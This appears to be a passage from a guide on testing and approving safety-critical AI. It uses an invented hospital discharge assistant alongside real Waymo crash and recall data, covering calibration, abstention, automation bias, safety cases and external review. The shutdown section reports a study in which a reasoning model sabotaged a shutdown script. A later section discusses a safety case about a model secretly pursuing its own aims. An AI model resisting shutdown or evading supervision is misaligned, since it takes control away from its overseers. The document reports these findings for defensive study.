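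Showing that a system is safer than human drivers takes more testing than showing that it matches them. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that the same research called for 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. The paper criticises the calculation for using the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are only a few crashes.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list objects that engineers know more about a car than its mileage, so the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had from their design and precautions. This is right, and it applies to the hospital's assistant too. But that earlier confidence needs its own evidence. The contributor also still finds the simple calculation useful for exposing claims that are far too optimistic.

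Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. That 95% reduction is the difference between about 3 crashes and the 58 expected with human drivers. Even the upper bound on the count of 3, about 7.8, is 87% below 58.

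Waymo could show this with fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock required because serious injuries are much more common than deaths and the difference from human drivers is very large. Safety claims about deaths alone are still hard to support, because even if none of Waymo's cars had been in a fatal crash, its 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed.

Safety claims about individual cities are even harder to support. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in the Atlanta area, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles without one. At the human rate Waymo uses for comparison, they would have had about 1.9. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of no serious crashes over that distance, so the Atlanta record alone is very weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer.

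Waymo also adjusts the human baseline for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises the baseline's injury crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without the second adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, so Waymo's cars would still have fewer of them than human drivers.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, though it publishes the data and journals have reviewed the methods. In an independent study of about 50 million earlier miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes that must be reported to police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher rate than human drivers. Waymo's newer figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a different period and type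 of crash. These results also don't apply to every road, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and includes no city with much snow, and the cars use only roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

### Trends and clustered failures

A trend in failures per unit of exposure, such as miles driven or drafts written, can still mislead. Pan and colleagues looked for trends in Californian records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode. They fitted a Poisson model to each company's monthly events per mile from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month. The slope was −0.021, with a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.011, which looks like weak evidence of improvement.

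The Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice that variance, a pattern called overdispersion. It happens when failures come in clusters, perhaps because of a software fault or a month on difficult routes. To correct for it, Pan and colleagues multiplied the slope's standard error by the square root of 2.03, raising it to 0.016, which made the slope too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The improvements at two other companies, Cruise and Pony AI, could still be distinguished from zero after the same correction.

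The hospital can check its own counts in a few minutes. Suppose it finds 6, 2, 11, 1, 9 and 7 serious errors in the drafts from six successive months. The mean is 6 and the variance is 15.2, about 2.5 times as large, so standard errors should be about 1.6 times those from the Poisson model. If the team ignored this, it might mistake the fall from 11 errors to 1 for a real improvement. But correcting the standard error doesn't explain why the errors cluster, so the team should also find out what happened in the third month.

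### Accelerated testing

Accelerated testing makes failures appear sooner, but running more tasks is the only form of it that can directly give the failure rate in normal use. If the hospital runs a year's worth of typical discharges through the assistant in a week, it can use the resulting error rate as an estimate of the rate on the ward, provided the extra load doesn't itself cause errors.

Failure rates measured on harder inputs or in worse conditions are difficult to convert into a rate for ordinary use. Engineers who heat a component to age it can often make the conversion because they know how temperature speeds up the wear that occurs in normal use. Nobody has a comparable law for AI. A misleading letter in a patient's file, for example, may cause an AI assistant to make an error it would never make otherwise, rather than making its usual errors happen sooner.

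The team can convert some results by weighting them. Suppose it deliberately tests 1,000 patients with kidney disease and 2,000 others, and finds 6 serious errors, all in the first group. The raw rate is 2 per 1,000, which looks like a clear failure. But only 10% of patients have kidney disease, so the weighted estimate is:

0.1 × 6/1,000 + 0.9 × 0/2,000 = 0.6 per 1,000

Testing the harder cases exposed a weakness that a random sample of 3,000 would probably have shown only once or twice, but it didn't reduce the number of ordinary cases the hospital needs to test. The bound for the other 2,000 patients is 1.5 per 1,000. Because they represent 90% of discharges, failures among these patients alone could put the assistant over its limit.

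Mathematical proof can reduce the number of tests needed where stress testing can't. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines sampling with mathematical analysis of a program, so that testers need to sample only the inputs the analysis doesn't cover. If the hospital could prove that fixed software rules made a serious error impossible in 80% of drafts, the remaining 20% could have an error rate of 1 in 200 without exceeding the overall limit. About 600 clean tests of those drafts would then be enough. This would require an actual proof, because a rule that only seems reliable still needs testing.

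Skilled red-teamers can also provide more evidence per test, but Kaur cautions against counting each of their attempts as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. How much evidence a failed attack provides depends on how often the same team would succeed against a system known to be unsafe and against one known to be acceptable. In Kaur's illustration, with success rates of 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test prompts. If the team would succeed 90% of the time against both, its failure provides no evidence about the system's safety. The hospital could measure the first rate by giving its red-teamers a copy of the assistant with a hidden fault and seeing how often they find it.

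## Testing whether the system fails safely

Even a very large test on ordinary discharges leaves out patients outside the discharge assistant's envelope, such as children and people on trial drugs. The hospital needs separate tests to show that the assistant fails safely when staff request drafts for them anyway. (The hospital's figures are still invented.)

### Safe states

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without hurting anyone until a person deals with the problem. Which state is safe depends on what the system does, and nearly every safe state can cause harm of its own.

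| System | Safe state | How it can still cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Stops out of the way of traffic | Blocks an ambulance if there is nowhere to pull over |
| Image classifier | Gives no label and sends the scan to a specialist | Delays an urgent diagnosis |
| Software agent | Halts and undoes its changes | Removes something other people have started to rely on |
| Chatbot | Refers the user to a person | Nobody answers at night |
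| Discharge assistant | Writes no draft and tells the pharmacist why | The patient goes home without a sheet |

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused this kind of harm on a large scale. It affected nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in these requests delayed the replies, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Stopped cars added to the gridlock, and Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park,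 then returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

A test of a single car would have missed the problem, because one car waiting at a dark junction is harmless. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency services after an earthquake or during a fire. Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

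Waymo responded with an update that lets its cars cross dark junctions more decisively. Fewer cars will wait for help, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions. The update is therefore an improvement only if those checks rarely prevented a mistake.

The hospital could have a similar problem if its record system failed one morning and the assistant handed every patient over to the pharmacists. They need about 14 hours a day to review 274 drafts. If each set of instructions takes 15 minutes to write from scratch, they would need about 68 hours for the same patients. The hospital should therefore rehearse a day-long failure and decide beforehand which patients get their instructions first.

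### Four steps to test

Safe failure usually takes four steps. The system or a monitor detects that the system is outside its operating envelope, the system switches to a safe state, a person takes over, and someone restores normal service once the cause is gone.

Waymo's recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, include failures that happened after detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping, so they didn't reach the safe state. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing. During the power cut, detection and stopping mostly worked, but the people who were supposed to help received too many requests. A team that tested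 only detection could have missed all three failures.

Waymo's software fix for school bus violations may not have worked either. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the update had failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed it.

To test all four steps, the hospital's team can request a draft for a patient on a trial drug. The assistant should flag the drug as unknown, and no draft should reach the printer. A pharmacist should receive the case, with the reason, before the patient is due to leave. The next ordinary patient should then get a normal draft, because an assistant that stays in its safe state has also failed.

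Ordinary software should do as much of the detection as possible. It can check a patient's age or compare each drug with the reference list, and it doesn't depend on the model noticing that something is unfamiliar. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent a written procedure that includes when to stop or ask for help, then enforcing it with permissions and checks the agent can't waive.

### Confidence scores

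Software can't recognise every difficult case by a simple rule. For example, a patient may have an unusual combination of common illnesses. For these cases, the assistant needs a score for how likely its draft is to be right. It could rate its own confidence, or write several drafts and measure how often they agree.

The score is calibrated if it matches how often the drafts are right:

P(draft is right, given a score of s) = s

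Of 1,000 drafts with a score of 0.99, about 990 should be right. If only 950 are, the assistant is overconfident. Besides being calibrated, the assistant must give wrong drafts lower scores than right ones. If 97% of all drafts are right and the assistant gives every one a score of 0.97, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which drafts to withhold.

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its score is above a threshold. Testers measure the result with two numbers:

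coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective error = wrong answers / cases answered

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers the selective error if the scores rank the cases well. Testers should report both numbers, because either alone can mislead.

If the scores are calibrated, the hospital can derive a threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. The assistant should answer only when

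(1 − s) × cost of an error < cost of a handover

If a serious error is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary handover, the assistant should answer only when s is above 0.999. Calibration this close to 1 is hard to check. By the rule of three, the hospital would need about 3,000 drafts with scores around 0.999 and no errors among them to show that the error rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Scores that are calibrated for ordinary adults may also be far too high for patients outside the envelope.

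### A test with 10,000 cases

The hospital tests the assistant on 1,000 out-of-scope cases and 9,000 in-scope cases. The assistant hands over 940 of the out-of-scope cases and answers the other 60. It also needlessly hands over 450 of the in-scope cases.

The missed handover rate is 60/1,000, or 6%, and the needless handover rate is 450/9,000, or 5%. The team then tries a stricter threshold.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
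|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope cases answered | 60 (6%) | 20 (2%) |
| In-scope cases handed over | 450 (5%) | 1,350 (15%) |
| Total handovers | 1,390 | 2,330 |
| Total drafts | 8,610 | 7,670 |

The stricter threshold would be safer if pharmacists had unlimited time. If the hospital has 100,000 requests a year in the same proportions, the stricter threshold would prevent 400 out-of-scope drafts but cause 9,000 more needless handovers. Each handover takes a pharmacist 12 minutes longer than reviewing a draft, so the change would add about five hours of pharmacist work a day.

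Suppose 1 in 10 out-of-scope drafts contains a serious error, and 2 in 3,000 in-scope drafts do, as in the earlier test. If pharmacists catch 90% of these errors, about 12 a year would reach patients at the original threshold, which is over the hospital's limit of 10. The stricter threshold would reduce this to about 7 if the hospital hired more pharmacists. Otherwise, the current pharmacists would have to review the remaining drafts at nearly 40 an hour. In the earlier workload example, pharmacists working at that pace caught only 80% of errors, so about 14 a year would reach patients, more than at the original threshold.

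The share of handovers that are needless also depends on how many requests are out of scope. In this test, 10% of cases are out of scope and about a third of handovers are needless. If only 1% of real requests were out of scope, the same handover rates for in-scope and out-of-scope requests would make 84% of handovers needless. Pharmacists might reasonably start to treat handovers as a nuisance and stop reading the reasons for them.

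### How well language models know when to abstain

The way developers score language models can encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. They suggest telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses the model 9 points, so a guess is worthwhile only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right.

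OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its 2025 models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, the older model is slightly better, though it made almost three times as many errors. But the newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered (26 out of 48), so it often answered when it should have abstained.

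*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with no good answer, such as those with missing information or a false assumption. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and training models to reason step by step made them about 24% worse at it on average. A carefully written prompt helped but didn't solve the problem. The effect of reasoning training matters for the hospital because a supplier may present a reasoning model as a simple upgrade.

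These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may abstain more reliably. But agents were still inconsistent in 2026, as Anthropic found when it replayed its cybersecurity incidents. The hospital therefore has to test its own version with the kinds of missing information it encounters, rather than rely on a general reputation for caution.

### Handing over to a person

A handover isn't complete until someone acts on it. If 5% of the 940 correct handovers sat in a queue until after the patient had left, 47 patients would go home without instructions. Adding the 60 missed cases would bring the total to 107 failures in 1,000 out-of-scope cases, but the assistant's own score would still be 94%.

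The person who takes over also has to be qualified and able to see what is going on. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has adopted rules that set qualification and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants who support driverless cars. SFist (2026) described a passenger's video from May in which a remote operator had taken over a Waymo car before it drove through cones on a freeway. The video doesn't establish what the operator did, but it is a good reason to also test what happens after a takeover.

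Pharmacists also review the drafts that the assistant doesn't hand over, and the main danger there is automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group did much worse with wrong suggestions, dropping from 82% to 46%.

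The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Rosbach and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct first estimate at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. This was one small experiment on one task, so the hospital still needs to test its own pharmacists at 20 and 40 drafts an hour.

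For the most dangerous medicines, the hospital could have the pharmacist enter a dose before seeing the assistant's. This is slower, but it keeps the pharmacist's judgement independent of the assistant's. NIST also suggests keeping statistics on how often people override a system. These need careful interpretation, because a fall in the override rate from 5% to 1% could mean that the assistant has improved or that pharmacists have stopped checking. The hospital can tell which by planting errors and seeing whether pharmacists still find them.

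### Tool failures

A team using chaos engineering should inject both tool faults that return an error message and faults that look like normal results. The first kind is easier to handle, and the second is more dangerous.

| Injected fault (invented) | Unsafe response | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory request times out | Drafts without the result, or keeps trying all afternoon | Tries twice more, then hands over |
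| Medication list comes back empty | Assumes the patient takes nothing | Asks the pharmacist to confirm |
| Kidney result arrives in the wrong units | Calculates a dose from it | Rejects a value outside the possible range |
| Connection returns halfway through a draft | Mixes old and new results | Starts the draft again |

Pan and colleagues list unlimited retries and late escalation as failures of an agent's operating loop. The pass rule should therefore include a time limit, because an assistant that correctly hands over a patient after three hours of retrying has probably left the pharmacist no time to help.

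### Rollback and shutdown

An agent that stops halfway through a task can leave things worse than if it had finished. Suppose the hospital later allows the assistant to change prescriptions. If it cancels an old blood thinner and someone shuts it down before it orders the new one, the patient has neither. To test rollback, the team should interrupt the agent after every step, undo its work and compare the records with a copy made before it started.

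Some actions can't be undone. If the assistant has sent the new prescription to a local pharmacy, it can send a cancellation, but the patient may already have the tablets. Pan and colleagues advise recording how recoverable each item in an agent's saved state is, including the agent's effects outside the system. The hospital could use this record to decide which actions need a person's approval first.

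A shutdown test should take place while the system is busy. The team presses stop during a simulated Friday afternoon, then checks for copies of the assistant that are still running and drafts still waiting to print. Under California's rules for driverless cars, emergency officials can electronically direct a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The hospital could set a similar limit, requiring that no new draft appear more than two minutes after a pharmacist presses stop, and then measure whether the assistant meets it.

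With agents, the team also has to check whether the model interferes with the switch. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Palisade Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer partway through. It reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The task was artificial and the model is old, but the switch should still be on a system the agent has no permission to change. This is easy to do, and it means that stopping the agent doesn't depend on its cooperation.

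NIST also suggests using red-team exercises to test whether a system can return to normal function. When the assistant restarts, drafts it wrote before the shutdown may be out of date, so the software should discard them and request new ones.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's cars had problems with freeway construction zones for most of 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes six events in Phoenix in April, when its cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles.

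Waymo said its cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second problem is easy to miss in testing, because a car might respond correctly to cones alone and to a swerving truck alone, but drive through the cones to avoid the truck. Testers therefore need cases in which two hazards call for different responses.

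The remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities, slowed cars that might be in a construction zone and made more remote assistance available. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and public rides restarted in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

It didn't fully work. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. On 10 November, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

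In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions and that it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

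Both statements can be true. The DMV acted on the harm that could have come to the workers, and the hospital also grades its errors by potential harm. Waymo's favourable comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it couldn't have revealed this problem. In May, the company told SFist that its cars safely passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, 11 incidents in 40 days would be about 1 in every 36,000 passes. But the daily figure doesn't separate freeways from city streets, so the rate for freeway closures could be far higher.

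Waymo issued another recall in November, covering 4,488 vehicles. The company had not finished a software fix, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. This is a sensible safe state, because a car that stops in a fast lane may be in more danger than one that keeps moving.

Before its cars can return, Waymo must give the DMV enough evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, ABC News reported. This evidence will be hard to collect. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with a closure ends in a car driving into it, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. The order also bars Waymo from testing its autonomous vehicles on California's freeways, so much of the evidence will probably have to come from simulation and test tracks. Waymo will need to show that these tests reproduce the conditions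 that confused its cars.

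## Deciding on release

California's regulator will decide whether Waymo's evidence is good enough for its cars to return to the freeway. In the invented example of the discharge assistant, the hospital itself has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for release. It adds up the remaining risk, writes down the argument that the assistant is safe, and asks people who didn't build the assistant to look for flaws in that argument. One named person then makes the decision and must be free to refuse release.

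### Adding up the remaining risk

A risk register lists each risk with its estimated size and the person responsible for it. Under Witte's draft guide, organisations use the registers for individual systems to build a risk profile of the whole enterprise, so that leaders can compare risks. The hospital's first entries were mostly guesses, and it should now replace them with test results.

| Route by which a serious error reaches a patient (invented) | Estimate per year | Weakest part of the evidence | Responsible |
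|---|---|---|---|
| Error in a draft that the pharmacist misses | 7 (upper bound 21) | Tests found only 2 errors | Chief pharmacist |
| Error the pharmacist adds while editing | 2 | Nobody has measured it | Pharmacy manager |
| Draft for a patient outside the envelope | 0.6 | Assumes 1% of requests are out of scope | Ward managers |
| Draft from an outdated medication list | Near 0 (upper bound 0.5) | 300 test cases | Records manager |

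The total is about 9.6 errors a year, just inside the hospital's limit of 10. The test result looked better by itself, because 7 errors seemed to leave plenty of room. The other routes use up nearly all of it, and the hospital had wanted to keep the known routes to 7 so that there was some allowance for unknown ones. If the first row is really at its upper bound, the total is about 24. (The team shouldn't add all the upper bounds together, since it is unlikely that every estimate is wrong by that much in the same direction.)

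Under MANAGE 1.3, NIST lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Transferring the risk does little for safety here, because a contract could make the supplier pay for a fatal overdose but could not reverse the death.

### The structure of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and the aerospace, car and healthcare industries now use them too.

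A case has four main parts. The claim is what the organisation wants people to believe, and the evidence is what it has found. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The assumptions are what must be true for the argument to work. Teams most often neglect the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template for this omission. The template uses test results to support a claim that there is no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no explanation of why those tests would reveal the risk.

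*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as an example. The top claim in its safety case is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The team first defines which pump it means, what routine use is and how safe is adequate. It then divides the claim by hazard (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection) and keeps dividing until each claim is narrow enough for evidence to support it.

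A short safety case for the assistant might make the top claim that, during a trial on three wards with a second pharmacist checking every approved sheet, at most 1 draft in 10,000 will lead to a patient going home with a serious dosing error on their sheet.

| Claim (invented) | Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few drafts contain a serious error | The test cases were a random sample of past discharges | 2 errors in 3,000 drafts | Patients on these wards resemble those in the sample |
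| Pharmacists stop most of the errors | The second pharmacist checks against the live record | The first caught 90% of planted errors, and the second caught 80% of the rest | Real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones |
| The assistant hands over patients it can't handle | Software checks age and drugs before the model drafts | It handed over 940 of 1,000 out-of-scope cases | Few real requests are out of scope |
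| Staff can stop it quickly | The switch is on a system the assistant can't change | In a drill, the last draft appeared 90 seconds after a pharmacist pressed stop | Somebody notices the problem |

The first two rows support the number in the top claim. At the upper bound of 2.1 errors per 1,000 drafts, the rate of errors that go home is:

2.1/1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42 per 10,000

This is within the limit, with some room for editing errors and out-of-scope drafts.

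Hawkins recommends keeping the reasons for trusting the evidence separate from the argument about risk. The qualifications of the pharmacists who graded the drafts are a reason to trust the grades, but they don't prevent overdoses. If the team mixes the two kinds of argument, a long case can be mostly about good procedures and contain very little about what might hurt a patient.

A safety case also needs an expiry condition. The hospital's would lapse when the supplier changes the model or when the trial ends, whichever comes first. Much of the evidence about the model itself belongs to the supplier, and the hospital may not be able to get it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model they are buying, but that developers of the most advanced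 models don't currently provide one.

### Confirmation bias

The main objection to safety cases is that a team arguing that its system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, whose work led to STPA, has pressed this criticism for years. Touzet and colleagues add, citing her, that a persuasive case can hide failures nobody has examined. A safety case writer needs only enough evidence to support the claim, whereas someone modelling risk has to follow every route to harm they can find. Safety case writers also tend to replace a claim they can't test with a similar one they can. For these reasons, Touzet and colleagues think a safety case can draw on a risk model but can't replace one.

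The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Its safety case had missed the key dangers, and in his official review Charles Haddon-Cave called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Both critics and defenders of safety cases cite this review. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites it as evidence that safety cases contributed to the accident by creating a "culture of paper safety". Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the aircraft would not have been lost if the team had prepared the case properly. The two readings are compatible, but only the second suggests that a better case would have helped.

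Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend the method in *Safety Cases*. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry but reject some other objections, such as the idea that teams only ever write safety cases at the end of development. To counter the bias, Hawkins proposes that the team stop after each step of the argument to look for reasons why that step might be wrong. He distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a wrong dose that both pharmacists missed in a rehearsal. An undercutting challenge weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false. For example, the earlier doubt about whether planted errors resemble real ones undercuts the 90% catch rate.

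Hawkins also warns that starting the case after building the system makes the bias more likely, because the team is then under pressure to show that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues also want the case to begin when development does. In their view, an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests without a crash are only part of the argument. They think most work on safety cases for advanced AI focuses too much on the moment of deployment. If the hospital had started its case while designing the assistant, it might have noticed much earlier that the pharmacist's screen and the assistant read the same overnight copy of the records.

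These replies are sensible proposals for better practice, but they don't provide evidence that it works. Habli and colleagues found little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety enough to justify their cost, and they call the evidence base poor. They wrote from the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious reason to understate its success. They also point out that most safety activities lack this evidence, because accidents that didn't happen are so hard to measure. A hospital should therefore use its safety case to expose weak reasoning, and shouldn't count having one as evidence of safety.

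### Review by people who didn't build the system

Under MEASURE 1.3, NIST asks organisations to involve independent assessors, or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. A detailed public example is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

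DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It claimed that the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and that it had failed tests of these abilities. The reviewers found that DeepMind's case didn't define severe harm, describe the system around the model or explain who would supervise it.

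They also attacked the claim about stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its faulty software sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. Neither incident involved stealth. Because both were accidents, they don't show how easily an AI system could cause harm on purpose. But they do show that ordinary supervision can fail to stop one bad change, and DeepMind's argument relied on such supervision being effective.

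The tests gave moderate evidence that the model couldn't do the specific test tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. The hospital has the same problem, because a test with planted errors gives weaker evidence about catching real ones.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on release or published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which may be harsh if the case was only research. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, also helped develop the review method the paper recommends. Still, anyone can check the gaps the reviewers found against the published case. The whole exercise took about four person-months.

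The hospital could ask a pharmacist and a safety engineer from another hospital to spend a week reviewing its case for releasing the assistant. They should list the hazards themselves before reading the hospital's list, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend, because it is hard to think of missing hazards after reading a finished list. They could then write a short argument against release.

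The hospital has to answer each objection in writing. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for objections to a safety case, including how serious each one is, the assumptions behind it and the reason for including or dismissing it. The reason for dismissing an objection is the most useful entry for a later assessor. It has to give evidence that somebody else can check, such as "We repeated the test with 100 subtle errors, and pharmacists caught 88," rather than "The team discussed this and was satisfied."

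### Two errors in 3,000: five options

The hospital should write its release rule before it sees the results. A reasonable rule would allow the assistant's release if the upper bound on the total is within the limit, and block it if the best estimate is over the limit. If the best estimate is within the limit but the upper bound isn't, the rule would allow release only with an extra safeguard that brings the upper bound down. The rule should also block release if the assistant fails a shutdown test, however low its error rate is.

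With an estimate of 9.6 and an upper bound of about 24, the result is inconclusive, and the hospital has five options.

| Option | Reason to choose it | What would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The hospital hasn't shown that it meets its limit | The old process turns out to cause more than 24 serious errors a year |
| Test more | The result may only reflect a small sample | The cause of the 2 errors is known and the team can repair it first |
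| Narrow the scope | The errors come from one kind of patient | Errors appear among the other patients, or staff get around the exclusion |
| Staged release | An extra check protects patients while the hospital collects evidence | The second pharmacist misses the same errors as the first |
| Accept the risk | The estimate is within the limit | The board isn't willing to have 24 errors a year |

**Refusing** release also carries risk, because patients still need instructions and pharmacists writing them by hand make errors too. If pharmacists make 30 serious errors a year that reach patients, refusing would leave patients worse off than releasing the assistant, even at the upper bound of the assistant's estimated errors. If they make 5, refusing is right, so the hospital needs its measured baseline to decide.

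**Testing more** is unlikely to succeed unless the team repairs the assistant first. Suppose the hospital runs a new test of 10,500 drafts and allows up to five serious errors. If the assistant's true rate is the estimated 2 in 3,000, it should make about seven errors and has only a 30% chance of passing. Two pharmacists would spend 1,050 hours in total grading the drafts. If the team can first reduce the error rate to a third of the limit, the chance of passing rises to about 86%, so the repair is a better use of the first few weeks.

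**Narrowing the scope** is an option when the errors have something in common, but it requires more testing. Suppose both errors involved blood thinners, which 10% of patients take. If the hospital excluded those patients, the remaining 2,700 drafts would all be clean, but the upper bound on their error rate would still be 1.1 per 1,000, slightly over the assistant's allowance. Even that figure is too favourable, because the team chose the exclusion after seeing which drafts failed. The hospital would need about 3,000 new clean drafts from the remaining patients. Pharmacists would also have to write 10,000 sheets a year by hand, which would take about 2,000 extra hours.

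A staged release is the best choice here. The assistant would start on three wards that produce about 90 drafts a day, and a second pharmacist would check every approved sheet. In about four months, the hospital would have 10,500 real drafts. It would expand the release only if they contained five or fewer serious errors, and it would end the trial as soon as a sixth occurred. If the assistant's true rate of serious errors were at the upper bound, the sixth would probably occur within about a month.

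At the estimated rate, the assistant would still have only a 30% chance of passing. But patients would have two checks in the meantime, and the hospital would learn what goes wrong on a real ward. For the trial to stay within the limit at the upper bound, the second pharmacist has to catch about 57% of the errors that the first one misses. The hospital should test this with planted errors before the trial starts. It should also avoid the three wards with the simplest patients, because success there would be weak evidence for the rest of the hospital.

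**Accepting the risk** would mean releasing the assistant everywhere with one pharmacist check. The hospital would have to record that it hasn't shown that it meets its limit, so it couldn't truthfully claim to satisfy MEASURE 2.6. Only the board, which set the limit, should make this choice. The choice might be defensible if the old process were much worse and no second pharmacist were available.

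### The person who decides

GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. At the hospital, a named executive, such as the medical director, should sign the release decision. The head of the project that bought the assistant is a poor choice, because refusing release would mean admitting that the project had failed. A committee can advise, but if its members approve a release together, each can later say they relied on the others.

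Safety engineers call this person the risk owner. Feakins and colleagues describe the choice as accepting the remaining risk or spending more to reduce it. The medical director needs the authority to do either. If she can refuse a release but can't pay for a second pharmacist, she may feel pushed into approving one she doesn't like.

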